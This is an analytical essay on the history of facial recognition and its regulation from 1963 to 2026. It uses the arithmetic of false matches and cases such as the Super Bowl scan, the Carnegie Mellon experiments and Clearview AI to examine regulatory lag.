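# Facial recognition governance from 1963 to 2026 and what it shows about AI regulatory lag

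## Face recognition and what regulatory lag means

Face recognition, or facial recognition, is the use of a computer to compare images of faces and estimate whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and pass through airport gates. Police use it to identify people in camera stills, and some companies sell searches of photographs they have collected from the internet. Research on it began in the 1960s, and governments were still writing laws for it in late 2026. That makes it one of the longer and better-documented cases of regulatory lag, the delay between a new technology and the legal response to it.

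In the late nineteenth century, the Paris police official Alphonse Bertillon combined mug shots with body measurements in a file that police could search by hand. He had noticed that finding one face among thousands of photographs is extremely difficult "if you have no other means but your eyes" (Tucker 2014, *How facial recognition technology came to be*). In the mid-1960s Woodrow Bledsoe, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, ran the first experiments with a partly automatic system, which relied on facial landmarks such as the width of the mouth. Computers can now search millions of faces in seconds, but a search of that size also turns up people who merely look like the person sought.

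### How a face search works

A search starts from one image, the probe. The software finds the face in it and usually rotates and crops it to a standard position. It then computes a face template, a string of numbers that summarises the face. Two templates should be similar only if they come from pictures of the same person. The software compares the probe's template with the templates in the gallery, the set of stored faces. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these programs, describes the usual design, in which the program makes N separate comparisons for a gallery of N faces, sorts the similarity scores, and returns the faces that score above a threshold as candidates.

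The operator chooses the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, which wrongly pair two different people, but it also discards more true matches. The procedure also doesn't establish whether the person in the probe is in the gallery at all, and if they are not, every candidate is the wrong person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)? (2025)* proposes a check for galleries that hold several pictures of each person. A trained classifier uses the ranks of the top candidate's other pictures to estimate whether the person in the probe is in the gallery. The check worked on mug shots and on blurred and low-resolution probes, so the problem is partly tractable, though the result is still an estimate.

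Two uses of face recognition differ a good deal in difficulty. Face verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Face identification compares a face with many stored faces to find out who it belongs to. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by against a watchlist (the police name for a gallery); EU law calls this real-time remote biometric identification. Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored image, such as a camera still, after the event. An officer with a live alert may have seconds to decide whether to stop someone, while a detective with a still has time to look for other evidence but usually has a much larger gallery and a worse picture.

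### Why identification is harder

The false match rate is the chance that a single comparison of two different people wrongly produces a match. Verification makes one comparison, so it runs that risk once. Identification compares a face with every face in a gallery, so the expected number of false matches per search is the false match rate multiplied by the size of the gallery. At a rate of 1 in a million, a search of 1 million faces produces one false match on average, and a search of 3 billion produces 3,000. The American company Clearview AI advertised a gallery of about 3 billion when the press first described it in 2020.

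The expected number of false matches is easily confused with the chance of getting at least one. NIST gives that chance as 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N times f only when N times f is small. For the gallery of 1 million, the chance is about 63 percent, since some searches return no strangers and others return two or three. For the gallery of 3 billion, a false match is almost certain. In live use, the expected number also grows with the number of people scanned. At the same f, scanning 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 would produce about 100 false alerts.

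I used one in a million to keep the arithmetic simple, but good programs do far better with good pictures. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports an older round of tests on 105 identification programs, with the threshold set so that no more than 0.3 percent of searches gave a false positive. With mug shots as probes and a gallery of 1.6 million mug shots, 45 of the programs were over 99 percent accurate. For a program that makes N separate comparisons, that threshold implies a false match rate f of roughly 1 in 500 million. At that rate, a search of 3 billion faces would still return about six strangers. Only three programs stayed above 99 percent when the gallery grew to 3 million and the two pictures were taken at least 12 years apart. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the larger gallery.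 Blur and low resolution, which are normal in surveillance footage, increase false matches again.

The simple formula does not fit every program. A significant minority do not search by making N separate comparisons, and NIST notes that some of these hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. The value of f also varies with the sex, age and country of birth of the two people being compared, so a person's risk depends on who else is in the gallery. Suppose someone's f is 1 in a million against people of their own group and 1 in 10 million against everyone else. A gallery of 1 million people drawn wholly from their group gives one expected false match. If only a tenth of the gallery comes from their group, the expected number falls to 0.19. A group that the police photograph and search more often therefore gets more false matches, even if the program is equally accurate for everybody.

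### Measuring the lag

Regulatory lag is the time between a stated starting event and a stated legal event, though complaints that the law is late seldom specify either. The starting event may be a demonstration (someone publicly shows that the capability works), a release (a company first sells or offers a product with it) or an exposure (the general public learns of the product, usually from the press). The legal event may be a rule's adoption, its application date (when its duties begin to bind) or its effect (a change in what companies or police forces do). Adoption and application can be years apart, and a rule may never have an effect.

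The case of Clearview AI shows how much the length of a regulatory lag depends on where the count stops. The company collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined it more than £7.5 million on 23 May 2022, 28 months later. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company was before the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026, still disputing the Commissioner's power to issue the fine. That was 81 months after the exposure. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), a notice from a barristers' chambers, also says the case centres on how far data protection law reaches across borders.

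The regulator acted 28 months after Clearview's exposure. The dispute over that action was still running at 81 months, so the time needed to make it final is at least that long. The regulator did not need a new law, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law from which Britain derived its own version, had applied since 25 May 2018. Measured from exposure to the application of the relevant rule, the lag is therefore minus 20 months. Counting from exposure also favours the authorities, because it leaves out the period when Clearview was already selling searches without the public's knowledge.

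### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The usual explanation for such delays is the pacing problem, a term that the law professor Gary Marchant has done much to promote. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he described it as "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that the gap is widening because computing power and biological knowledge grow exponentially, while statutes are written as if the world stood still and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react.

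Marchant's example of a static statute is American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of duties for polluted areas to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard regularly. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the schedule no longer made sense. This is an odd example for a claim about fast technology, because new technology didn't cause the problem. Congress failed to allow for changes to a standard that its own statute required the agency to review, which suggests that some apparent pacing problems are the result of poor drafting.

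Others doubt that speed is the main problem. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that AI has a pacing problem but argue that legislatures would struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones at any speed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, calls the view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". If that is right, a long interval before a new statute does not prove failure, since older law may already cover the case, as the GDPR's application date suggests it did for Clearview in Britain. What the older law could make the company do is a separate question, and the 81 months are a reason not to take too much comfort from its coverage.

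The second standard idea comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His "dilemma of control" is that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that the many writers who cite it rarely engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge's example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found them very hard to undo.

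Technologies become harder to change while regulation lags. Collingridge attributes this to interdependence, since changing one established technology means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political cause, the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. The political cause is likely to matter more for face recognition, because the software is physically easy to switch off but a police force that has come to rely on searches may resist losing them.

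*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem, but they need different remedies. A parliament that could legislate in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to legislate about.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict a technology's effects and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that without some forecast of the likely mistakes, nobody can judge how much to give up to keep a decision easy to correct. He also argues that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. In the case of face recognition,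 researchers demonstrated in 2011 that they could identify strangers from photographs on social media, years before Clearview had a product to sell. To the extent that lawmakers could have understood that demonstration, ignorance does not explain what they did next.

### Three kinds of lag

A single interval can include several delays with different causes. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, distinguishes these delays for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Observational lag is the time it takes for deployment and its effects to become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the further wait until help reaches those who bear the losses, in Liu's case workers and regions. The delays often come in that order, though Liu does not claim that they must.

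The scheme applies to Clearview with some adjustment. The observational lag runs from the company's first sales to January 2020, and the institutional lag starts then. The distributive lag lasts until people whose pictures the company collected receive some remedy.

Liu also gives an unusually definite test for when institutional lag ends. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded scheme or delivers material support. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The test is generous enough that the opening of the British investigation into Clearview would have ended the lag, well before the fine. It is stricter about plans to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports a consultation that ran from 4 December 2025 to 12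 February 2026 and states an intention to legislate on police use, but neither ends the lag under Liu's test.

### Dates, 1963 to November 2026

- 1963: Woodrow Bledsoe proposes a study of machine face recognition.
- 3 October 2008: Illinois enacts its Biometric Information Privacy Act.
- August 2011: Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrate the identification of strangers from Facebook photographs.
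- September 2014: The FBI announces that its Next Generation Identification system is fully operational.
- 25 May 2018: The GDPR begins to apply.
- 14 May 2019: San Francisco's Board of Supervisors votes to ban the city's use of face recognition.
- 18 January 2020: The New York Times exposes Clearview AI.
- June 2020: IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announce limits on their sale of face recognition.
- 21 April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
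- 23 May 2022: Britain's Information Commissioner fines Clearview AI.
- 13 June 2024: The European Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act.
- 2 February 2025: The AI Act's prohibitions begin to apply.
- 4 November 2026: The Home Office promises a statutory framework for police use of face recognition.

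## Warnings before the product existed, 1963 to 2012

### From secret research to open tests

Few people could have objected to the first research on face recognition, because very few knew about it. Bledsoe (1963), in *A Facial Recognition Project Report*, dated 30 January, proposed a deliberately easy test of whether a machine could name the person in a new picture when all the photographs were sharp and showed the face from the same angle. Panoramic Research, his company in Palo Alto, addressed the proposal to the King-Hurley Research Group, which a Washington Post reporter identified in 1978 as a front for the CIA. By 6 March 1964 Bledsoe had moved on to photographs with different angles and lighting, and he concluded that machine recognition for a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art".

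Bledsoe split the work between people and the computer. Nilsson (2010), in a history of artificial intelligence, explains that an operator used an electronic tablet to mark points on each photograph, such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes. The computer calculated 20 distances from these points, compared them with the distances stored for each known person, and returned the closest records. Operators processed about 40 pictures an hour, which was too slow for mass use.

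Peter Hart continued the work at the Stanford Research Institute from 1966. Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that Hart's computer consistently beat people at matching faces from a set of 2,000 photographs, but that the people did surprisingly badly. As late as 1973, Leon Harmon wrote in Scientific American that computer pattern recognition was too crude for faces. Both accounts can be right if Hart's computer, like Bledsoe's, depended on people to mark the features.

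Bledsoe's reports stayed out of public view for half a century. Justine Lange, who had become interested in them as a graduate student at New York University, traced copies to a University of Texas storage facility in 2012 and 2013 and put them online in 2016. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it held any. So 1963 is a poor starting point for measuring regulatory lag, because nobody had demonstrated anything in public and Bledsoe thought the task was out of reach.

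The next large American programme was public. In September 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) program to develop automatic face recognition for security, intelligence and police work. It had spent more than $6.5 million by 1998. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* reports that researchers usually claimed over 95 percent correct recognition, but on sets of fewer than 50 people, and that most researchers used their own pictures. So FERET's organisers photographed 1,199 people, in 14,126 images, and tested rival programs on the same faces. The gallery in the main test had 316 people in August 1994 and 817 in March 1995. In September 1996 the programs had to match 3,323 images against 3,816.

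Over 100 outside groups received part of the database, and many of the tested programs became the basis of commercial systems. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, note that by 1996 officials valued the face as a way to track and identify people without their explicit participation. This ability, which later alarmed critics, was therefore one of the government's reasons for paying for the research, and anyone who followed the programme could have known it.

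### The Super Bowl scan of 2001

On 28 January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, used face recognition on the crowd at the Super Bowl, the American professional football final. Cameras captured spectators' faces as they entered, and software compared them with a database of known criminals and suspected terrorists. Nobody had told the spectators. Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl* puts the crowd at 72,000, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) at 100,000.

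Accounts of the result also differ. The Los Angeles Times reported 19 matches, none of them with a serious criminal, and suspected that this had more to do with the system's poor reliability than with a lack of serious criminals in the crowd. Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans* reports that, according to police, the 19 had outstanding warrants. *This Week in Privacy History* (2010), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that the system identified no criminals. Police made no arrests, so there was little evidence of whether any of the matches was correct.

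Four days later, on 1 February, the ACLU (2001), the American civil liberties organisation, published a letter from its Florida branch to the mayor of Tampa. The branch complained that the police had put spectators through "a computerized police lineup as a condition of admission" and asked the city council to hold public hearings. It also asked who had authorised the system, whether the database held convicted criminals or only suspects, and what the police would have done with someone the computer picked out. Legislators and courts were still asking versions of these questions in 2026.

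In May 2001, John Woodward of the research organisation RAND countered in *Super Bowl Surveillance* that the scan was almost certainly constitutional, because the Supreme Court had held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in features they constantly show in public (Woodward, 2001). He saw little threat to privacy if the police merely compared faces with a watchlist and kept nothing. But he worried that once agencies linked their databases, the authorities could follow a person's movements or work out who had attended a political rally. He recommended published criteria for watchlists, limits on how long agencies keep data, logs of every search, criminal penalties for leaks, and independent oversight. He saw no urgency, writing that society would "have time to decide".

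That is a complete enough outline of a police face recognition law, and it was available 25 years before the Home Office promised one for Britain. Woodward was less reliable on bias. He thought software would be free of human prejudice because it measures faces and ignores skin colour, but NIST later found that false match rates vary with country of birth. When Tampa accepted a free trial of a street system with 36 cameras in the Ybor City nightlife district, the ACLU's Florida director, Howard Simon, predicted "high-tech racial profiling" in the group's second protest, in June (ACLU, 2001). He was worried about whom the operators would choose to follow, a problem that better software doesn't solve.

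The street system didn't work either. Its failure left opponents little to campaign against, but the police were still interested. By 2010 Tampa officers were photographing drivers at traffic stops and searching a gallery of 7.5 million mug shots, and they had made more than 500 arrests. This was easier than finding wanted people in a moving crowd because the person stood in front of the camera.

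The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened objections to face recognition. Bowyer (2004) cites a poll taken just afterwards in which 86 percent favoured using it to look for suspected terrorists at public events, and 81 percent still did six months later. Congress legislated on the technology that autumn, but only to have it tested. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reports that NIST examined 14 vendors' systems under a mandate in the Patriot Act, the main counter-terrorism law passed after the attacks.

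The information scholar Philip Agre was among the critics who kept objecting. In an essay from the early 2000s, he urged a decision on face recognition in public places "before the practice becomes entrenched", advice that reflects Collingridge's dilemma. The campaign Ban the Cams reposted the essay, *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code*, in 2019, two months after San Francisco's ban, which came more than 18 years after the Super Bowl.

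### The experiments of 2011

Accuracy improved greatly over the same period. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, track the false reject rate, the share of pairs of photos of the same person that a program fails to match. With the threshold set so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons of different people gave a false match, the best program in US government tests had a false reject rate of 54% in 1997, 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010. The rate fell 180-fold, halving about every 21 months.

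These numbers describe verification better than identification, where false matches increase with the size of the gallery. The three Carnegie Mellon University researchers wanted to know whether an outsider could still identify people with a commercial program called PittPatt, rented computers and photographs that anyone could find.

Their first experiment compared profile photographs from two websites. Without logging in to Facebook, they used a search engine to collect Facebook profiles of people who seemed to live in one North American city, and PittPatt found 110,984 faces in the photographs. They also took 5,818 profiles from a dating site where members used pseudonyms, and PittPatt found faces in 4,959 of them. Four processor cores then compared more than 500 million pairs of faces in about 15 hours.

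For each dating profile, the researchers kept only the best-scoring Facebook face and asked at least five people to judge whether the two pictures showed the same person. At least two-thirds of the judges called the pair a definite or likely match for 369 profiles, or 6.3 percent. Requiring only a simple majority raises the total to 610, or 10.5 percent. Among only the profiles in which PittPatt had found a face, the shares would be about 7 and 12 percent.

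The experiment's weak point is that nobody could confirm a match, because dating site members conceal their names. The judges may have accepted people who merely looked alike, and their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Other limitations pushed the figure down. The researchers used one Facebook photograph per person, ignored every candidate except the first, and could not match dating site members who were missing from their Facebook set. It's hard to say whether these errors cancel out, so "up to a tenth, by human judgment" is about as much as the experiment supports.

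The second experiment could be checked more firmly because the people were present. The researchers took three webcam pictures each of 93 passers-by who volunteered in a campus building, and compared them with 353,234 faces from the college's Facebook network. Three graders looked at the ten best candidates for each volunteer, and all three agreed on a match for 29 volunteers (31.18 percent). The search took 2.9 seconds of computing on average. In a live version with a smaller gallery, 33.3 percent of the volunteers picked themselves out of the results.

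This was much easier than recognising a stranger in the street, because the volunteers sat still in decent light, almost all of them were on Facebook, and the gallery came from their own college. But privacy settings did not always protect them. One volunteer had said beforehand that his settings would make him impossible to find, but the program found him in a photograph on a friend's profile. Almost half of the volunteers wrongly believed that strangers could not see their main profile picture.

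In the third experiment the researchers tested how much a face could reveal. They took names, interests, birth dates and home towns from the matched profiles, then used a method they had developed earlier to predict the first five digits of each person's Social Security number, which American banks and employers use to identify people. The method works because the government used to assign the numbers according to where and when people applied. Seven months later the researchers invited the 29 people they had identified to check the predictions, and 18 replied. On average, 3.72 of five predicted interests were right. The first five digits were right within two attempts for three of the 18 people, and within four attempts for five of them.

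Those percentages represent three people and five people, so they cannot give a reliable rate for the population, but they are far better than chance, which the researchers put at 0.0028 percent for two attempts. The researchers also built an iPhone app that photographed someone and displayed a predicted name and number over the face, but they never released it. The public learned of the work from Carnegie Mellon University's *Face Recognition Software, Social Media Sites Increase Privacy Risks* (2011), a press release issued on 1 August, three days before the team presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Days earlier, Google had bought PittPatt and taken it off the market.

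### What Acquisti told the Senate

On 18 July 2012 Alessandro Acquisti, the economist who led the study, appeared before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Al Franken. In *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (Acquisti, 2012), he gave the dating site result as about 10 percent, the looser of the two figures. He said the obstacles to recognising any given person in America were computing cost, false positives, poor pictures and the lack of photographs for part of the population. He called these obstacles "transient, not systemic" and thought mass-scale recognition would probably be feasible and economical "within a few years".

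He was right about computing. He had estimated that his equipment would need over four hours to compare one face with those of 280 million residents. By 2014, the largest machine Amazon rented out was more than 30 times as powerful, which would cut the time to about eight minutes. The supply of photographs also soon stopped being an obstacle, as Facebook alone held more than 250 billion by then.

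Programs also got better at recognizing faces in poor-quality pictures. In 2014 Facebook researchers presented DeepFace, which learned from four million labelled pictures and reached 97.35 percent accuracy on a standard set of photographs from the web. According to Raji and Fried, NIST measured a twentyfold improvement between 2014 and 2018, to a failure rate of 0.2 percent. Acquisti had assumed that errors would halve every two years, which was, if anything, too cautious. Results outside the laboratory were much worse. In eight London trials between 2016 and 2018, 96 percent of the identifications were false, and New York's transport authority dropped a pilot that had failed to identify anyone properly.

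"Transient" was too strong a word for false positives. The error rate per comparison fell, but galleries grew by a factor of thousands, so false positives remained a problem in the largest searches. They limit how far anyone should trust a result, but they did not stop companies from selling searches.

Acquisti's "within a few years" was more accurate for the technology than for the product. In 2014 an app called NameTag offered to identify people from online profiles, but the public did not learn about Clearview until 90 months after the hearing. Acquisti also expected the owners of the largest photo collections to control the use of face recognition, but Clearview was a start-up that owned no social network and collected other companies' pictures. His own experiment, in which three researchers did the same with a search engine, was a better guide to what happened than his forecast. He also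 thought face searches in the street might become as common as text searches, which has not happened.

His most important forecast for lawmakers was that industry self-regulation alone was unlikely to balance uses and abuses. He argued that companies were holding back only because they feared their customers' reaction, and that competition would wear down this restraint because a database of identified faces was so valuable. Google did hold back. It had already withheld its own face search app, and in 2013 it banned face recognition apps from Google Glass, its computerised spectacles. But a company's promise binds only that company, so the largest firms' restraint left the market open to a newcomer that had made no such promise.

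### What officials did with the warnings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, held a workshop on face recognition in December 2011 and published a staff report, *Facing Facts*, in October 2012. Its central recommendation was that companies get a person's express consent before identifying them to someone who could not otherwise have identified them. Had this been a binding rule, it would have prohibited most of Clearview's business more than seven years before the press exposed it. But the report was guidance, and the FTC stated that advice going beyond existing law was not a basis for enforcement.

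Thomas Rosch, the only commissioner to vote against the report, objected that nothing showed the feared misuse had happened or was likely to happen soon, so recommending costly safeguards was premature. This was a fair description of the evidence in 2012. The experiments had shown that strangers could be identified, but no company was yet selling this to the public at scale and no one could come forward as a victim. Acquisti had given the senators a list of options rather than a bill to pass, including consent requirements, moratoriums on particular uses and privacy legislation, and said that there was "no obvious silver bullet".

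The Department of Commerce then took the approach that Acquisti had warned about, bringing companies and campaigners together to write a voluntary code. Hartzog and Selinger recount that nine public interest groups walked out in 2015, largely because, in their view, the industry denied the value of obscurity, meaning the protection people have when strangers cannot easily find out who they are. European data regulators had issued guidelines too, but they could base theirs on a general privacy law. The United States had no federal equivalent, only state statutes such as the one Illinois passed in 2008.

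The absence of a product and of identifiable victims explains the lack of federal law in 2012 better than ignorance does, since a Senate subcommittee and a regulator had both heard the warning and the regulator had written down a workable rule. That explanation is weaker for later years. The privacy group EPIC called for a moratorium in February 2012, and headlines on its *Facial Recognition* page show Congress still weighing one in June 2021, 17 months after the exposure of Clearview had revealed both a product and identifiable victims.

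## Company restraint and the release of Clearview AI

For most Americans in the 2010s, the main limit on face searches was the reluctance of the companies that could offer them. Illinois and a few other states had biometric laws, but Congress had passed none. A company can adopt this kind of restraint quickly, without waiting for evidence of harm or a legislative majority, but it can drop it just as quickly.

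### What Google and Facebook withheld

Google had a face search tool by 2011. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* explains that users would have been able to photograph someone and then look for that person on the internet. Google's photo service, Picasa, already had a limited version, which suggested matches only among a user's own pictures. On 31 May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference: "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He knew of no other technology that Google had built and then decided to stop, according to Simpson (2011), in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*

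Earlier that month, at a Google conference in Britain, Schmidt had said that building a database of faces would be "crossing the creepy line". Newser reported his prediction that "some company" was "going to cross that line". A company did so about six years later.

His reasons were mixed. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who later exposed Clearview, recalls that he worried about what a dictator might do with the tool. ITPro ties the decision to criticism of earlier Google launches, notably the social network Buzz. IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) adds that, by his own account, he was partly trying to avoid regulation, because popularising the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences.

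Simpson, a campaigner at Consumer Watchdog, didn't believe him, because within two months Google bought PittPatt, whose software the Carnegie Mellon researchers had used to identify strangers. The purchase showed that Google still wanted the technology, but it did not lead to a public face search, so Schmidt's statement held up on that point.

Facebook's restraint was less visible. In early 2017 one of its engineers showed colleagues a smartphone, fixed to the brim of a baseball cap, that spoke the name of the person in front of it. The public learned of this only when Hill reported it in 2023. IAPP, summarising her article, notes that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an internal meeting in 2021 that naming people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial". Facebook held back only the naming of strangers, and for years it used face recognition to suggest whom to tag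 in users' photographs.

### The attempt at a voluntary code

The US Commerce Department tried to get companies to agree on common limits. On 3 December 2013 its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, announced talks between industry and privacy groups. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* describes the aim as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct", meaning that companies could choose whether to sign the code but would be bound by it if they did. The first meeting was on 6 February 2014. Consumer Watchdog lists Facebook and Microsoft among the participants, along with trade groups such as the Interactive Advertising Bureau and NetChoice.

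After 11 meetings, nine privacy advocates, including people from the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced on 16 June 2015 that they were leaving the talks. Their joint statement said that the industry side could not agree on a single concrete case in which a company should need a person's permission to use face recognition (EFF, 2015). The advocates also failed to get agreement on what they considered the bare minimum, that an unfamiliar company should not use face recognition to follow passers-by in the street and identify them by name.

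AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) quotes an industry reply that consensus was possible on transparency, notice, data security and "meaningful control" over sharing with anyone who would not otherwise have access. This offer was close to the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 recommendation, but it left out express consent. "Control" could mean just a setting that people have to find and switch off.

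Grant (2015) argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that the process was bound to fail because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their present or future business. But Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy scholar who signed the joint statement, told Computerworld that most leading companies already turned on face recognition only for customers who opted in. He credited state laws and "good business sense", and said the trade associations were less protective than their own members. If so, the two views are largely compatible, since companies were willing to act cautiously as long as no rule required it.

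The remaining participants finished NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* on 15 June 2016, 30 months after the announcement. The document does not require companies to get consent. Companies are "encouraged" to publish their policies, to consider whether people enrolled voluntarily, and to let people control the sharing of their face templates with outsiders. The document excludes law enforcement and security uses such as catching shoplifters.

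The NTIA recommendations would not have constrained Clearview even if the company had signed them. They do not cover police forces, which were Clearview's main customers. Their one recommendation about sharing would not have covered the photographs and links that Clearview's searches return, because a footnote excludes photographs of faces from facial recognition data. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) credited the document only with strengthening the case for legislation.

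### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian computer engineer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani, were building their face search tool within months of those talks ending. Harvard Gazette (2023) dates the app's launch to 2017. Hill told the EFF's podcast that one of the tool's first uses, before it was called Clearview, was at the DeploraBall, a party for Donald Trump's supporters around his inauguration in January 2017.

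The company filled its gallery by scraping, which means using a program to copy content from web pages. Venmo, a payment app, was one of the first sources. Its home page displayed real transactions as they happened, with users' profile pictures and links to their profiles. Ton-That's scraper visited the page every few seconds and collected millions of faces. Privacy campaigners had long complained that Venmo made transactions public by default, but they were worried about what the payments revealed. The company also scraped many more pictures from Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram.

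To use the app, an officer uploads a photograph. The software returns other pictures that it matches to the same face, each with a link to the page it came from. Those pages often give the person's name, employer or friends. Clearview argues that Google does the same for web pages (Reason, 2024). The comparison is fair when it comes to copying, but a face search also finds unlabelled pictures that a name search would miss, including ones the person never knew were online.

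Clearview offered officers free trials, and in February 2019 the Indiana State Police became its first paying customer. That is the release date used here, though private individuals had the app earlier. By January 2020 more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in secret. Hornyak, writing in Literary Review, attributes this number to Clearview, and it probably includes agencies where an officer had only tried the app. In February 2020 BuzzFeed News reported, based on leaked records, that people at more than 2,200 organisations, including private companies, had accounts.

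Hill found that Clearview was watching her while she investigated it. A detective in Texas agreed to run her photograph, and within seconds the company's technical support phoned to ask why he had uploaded a picture of a New York Times reporter. The incident, reported in the New Statesman, shows that a private company could see whom the police were searching for and intervene.

The New York Times published Hill's article on 18 January 2020, 11 months after the first sale and about three years after the app's first uses. The article reported that the gallery held more than 3 billion images, again by the company's count. Hill later said in Tech Policy Press' *Your Face Belongs to Us* that people were shocked partly because they had thought face recognition didn't work well.

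Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo sent letters demanding that Clearview stop collecting their users' pictures and delete what it had. About four years later, as far as Hill knew, Clearview had not changed its practices and none of the four had sued. The lawsuits and fines against Clearview came from other people and from regulators. The gallery reached 30 billion images by 2023, and by January 2024 the company was advertising more than 40 billion. At the false match rate of 1 in 500 million used earlier, a search of 40 billion separate images would return about 80 wrong matches, compared with six for the 2020 gallery.

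### PimEyes

Clearview eventually restricted itself to government customers, but anyone can run a similar search on PimEyes, which two Polish programmers founded in 2017. Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous': Why even Google was afraid to release this technology*, reports that a basic search is free and that subscribers can get an alert when a new picture of a face appears online. PimEyes had about 12 employees.

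PimEyes's rules allow people to search only for themselves or for someone who has consented, but nothing stops them from uploading a stranger's picture. The site does not display names. Its chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, said, "We identify websites that identify images similar to the search material." Users can usually get a name by opening the linked page. Gobronidze also said that critics overstated the abuse, since the site's detection tools had caught only a few hundred cases of stalking, searches for children and similar misuse. That count leaves out any abuse the tools missed, so it is weak evidence of how much there was.

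### Why small companies could do it

Hill calls Clearview's achievement an ethical breakthrough rather than a technological one, though she at first assumed that some mastermind had beaten Google and Facebook to the technology. Researchers at the large companies had published much of what a newcomer needed. Facebook presented DeepFace in 2014, and other groups released working code soon afterwards.

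Clearview could also collect photos without owning a social network, because websites had spent years pressing users to show their faces and anyone with a scraper could copy the pictures. A start-up with a few investors could afford the storage and computing.

Reputation is probably the more important difference. Google had hundreds of millions of users who might object and governments that might retaliate, the risks Schmidt described. An unknown company faced neither. Its customers were police officers who liked the product and had their own reasons for not discussing it, so the public could not object until a journalist found the company. By then it had a large gallery, and hundreds of agencies depended on the product or at least wanted to keep it.

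### The pauses of June 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition, though their promises differed a good deal.

IBM went furthest. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. The term "general-purpose" allowed for some exceptions, and in 2023 IBM took a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including face matching for the police. IBM said this was consistent with its promise.

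Amazon announced on 10 June that it would stop police from using its Rekognition software for one year, to give Congress time to write rules. Groups that use it to find missing children and trafficking victims could continue. Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. Amazon did not make clear whether federal agencies counted as police. In January 2024, a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition on images and video.

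Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". It was not selling to them at the time, so the promise affected only future sales. In 2022 it began requiring all customers to apply for access to its face service, and in 2024 it barred American police from using its hosted OpenAI models for face recognition.

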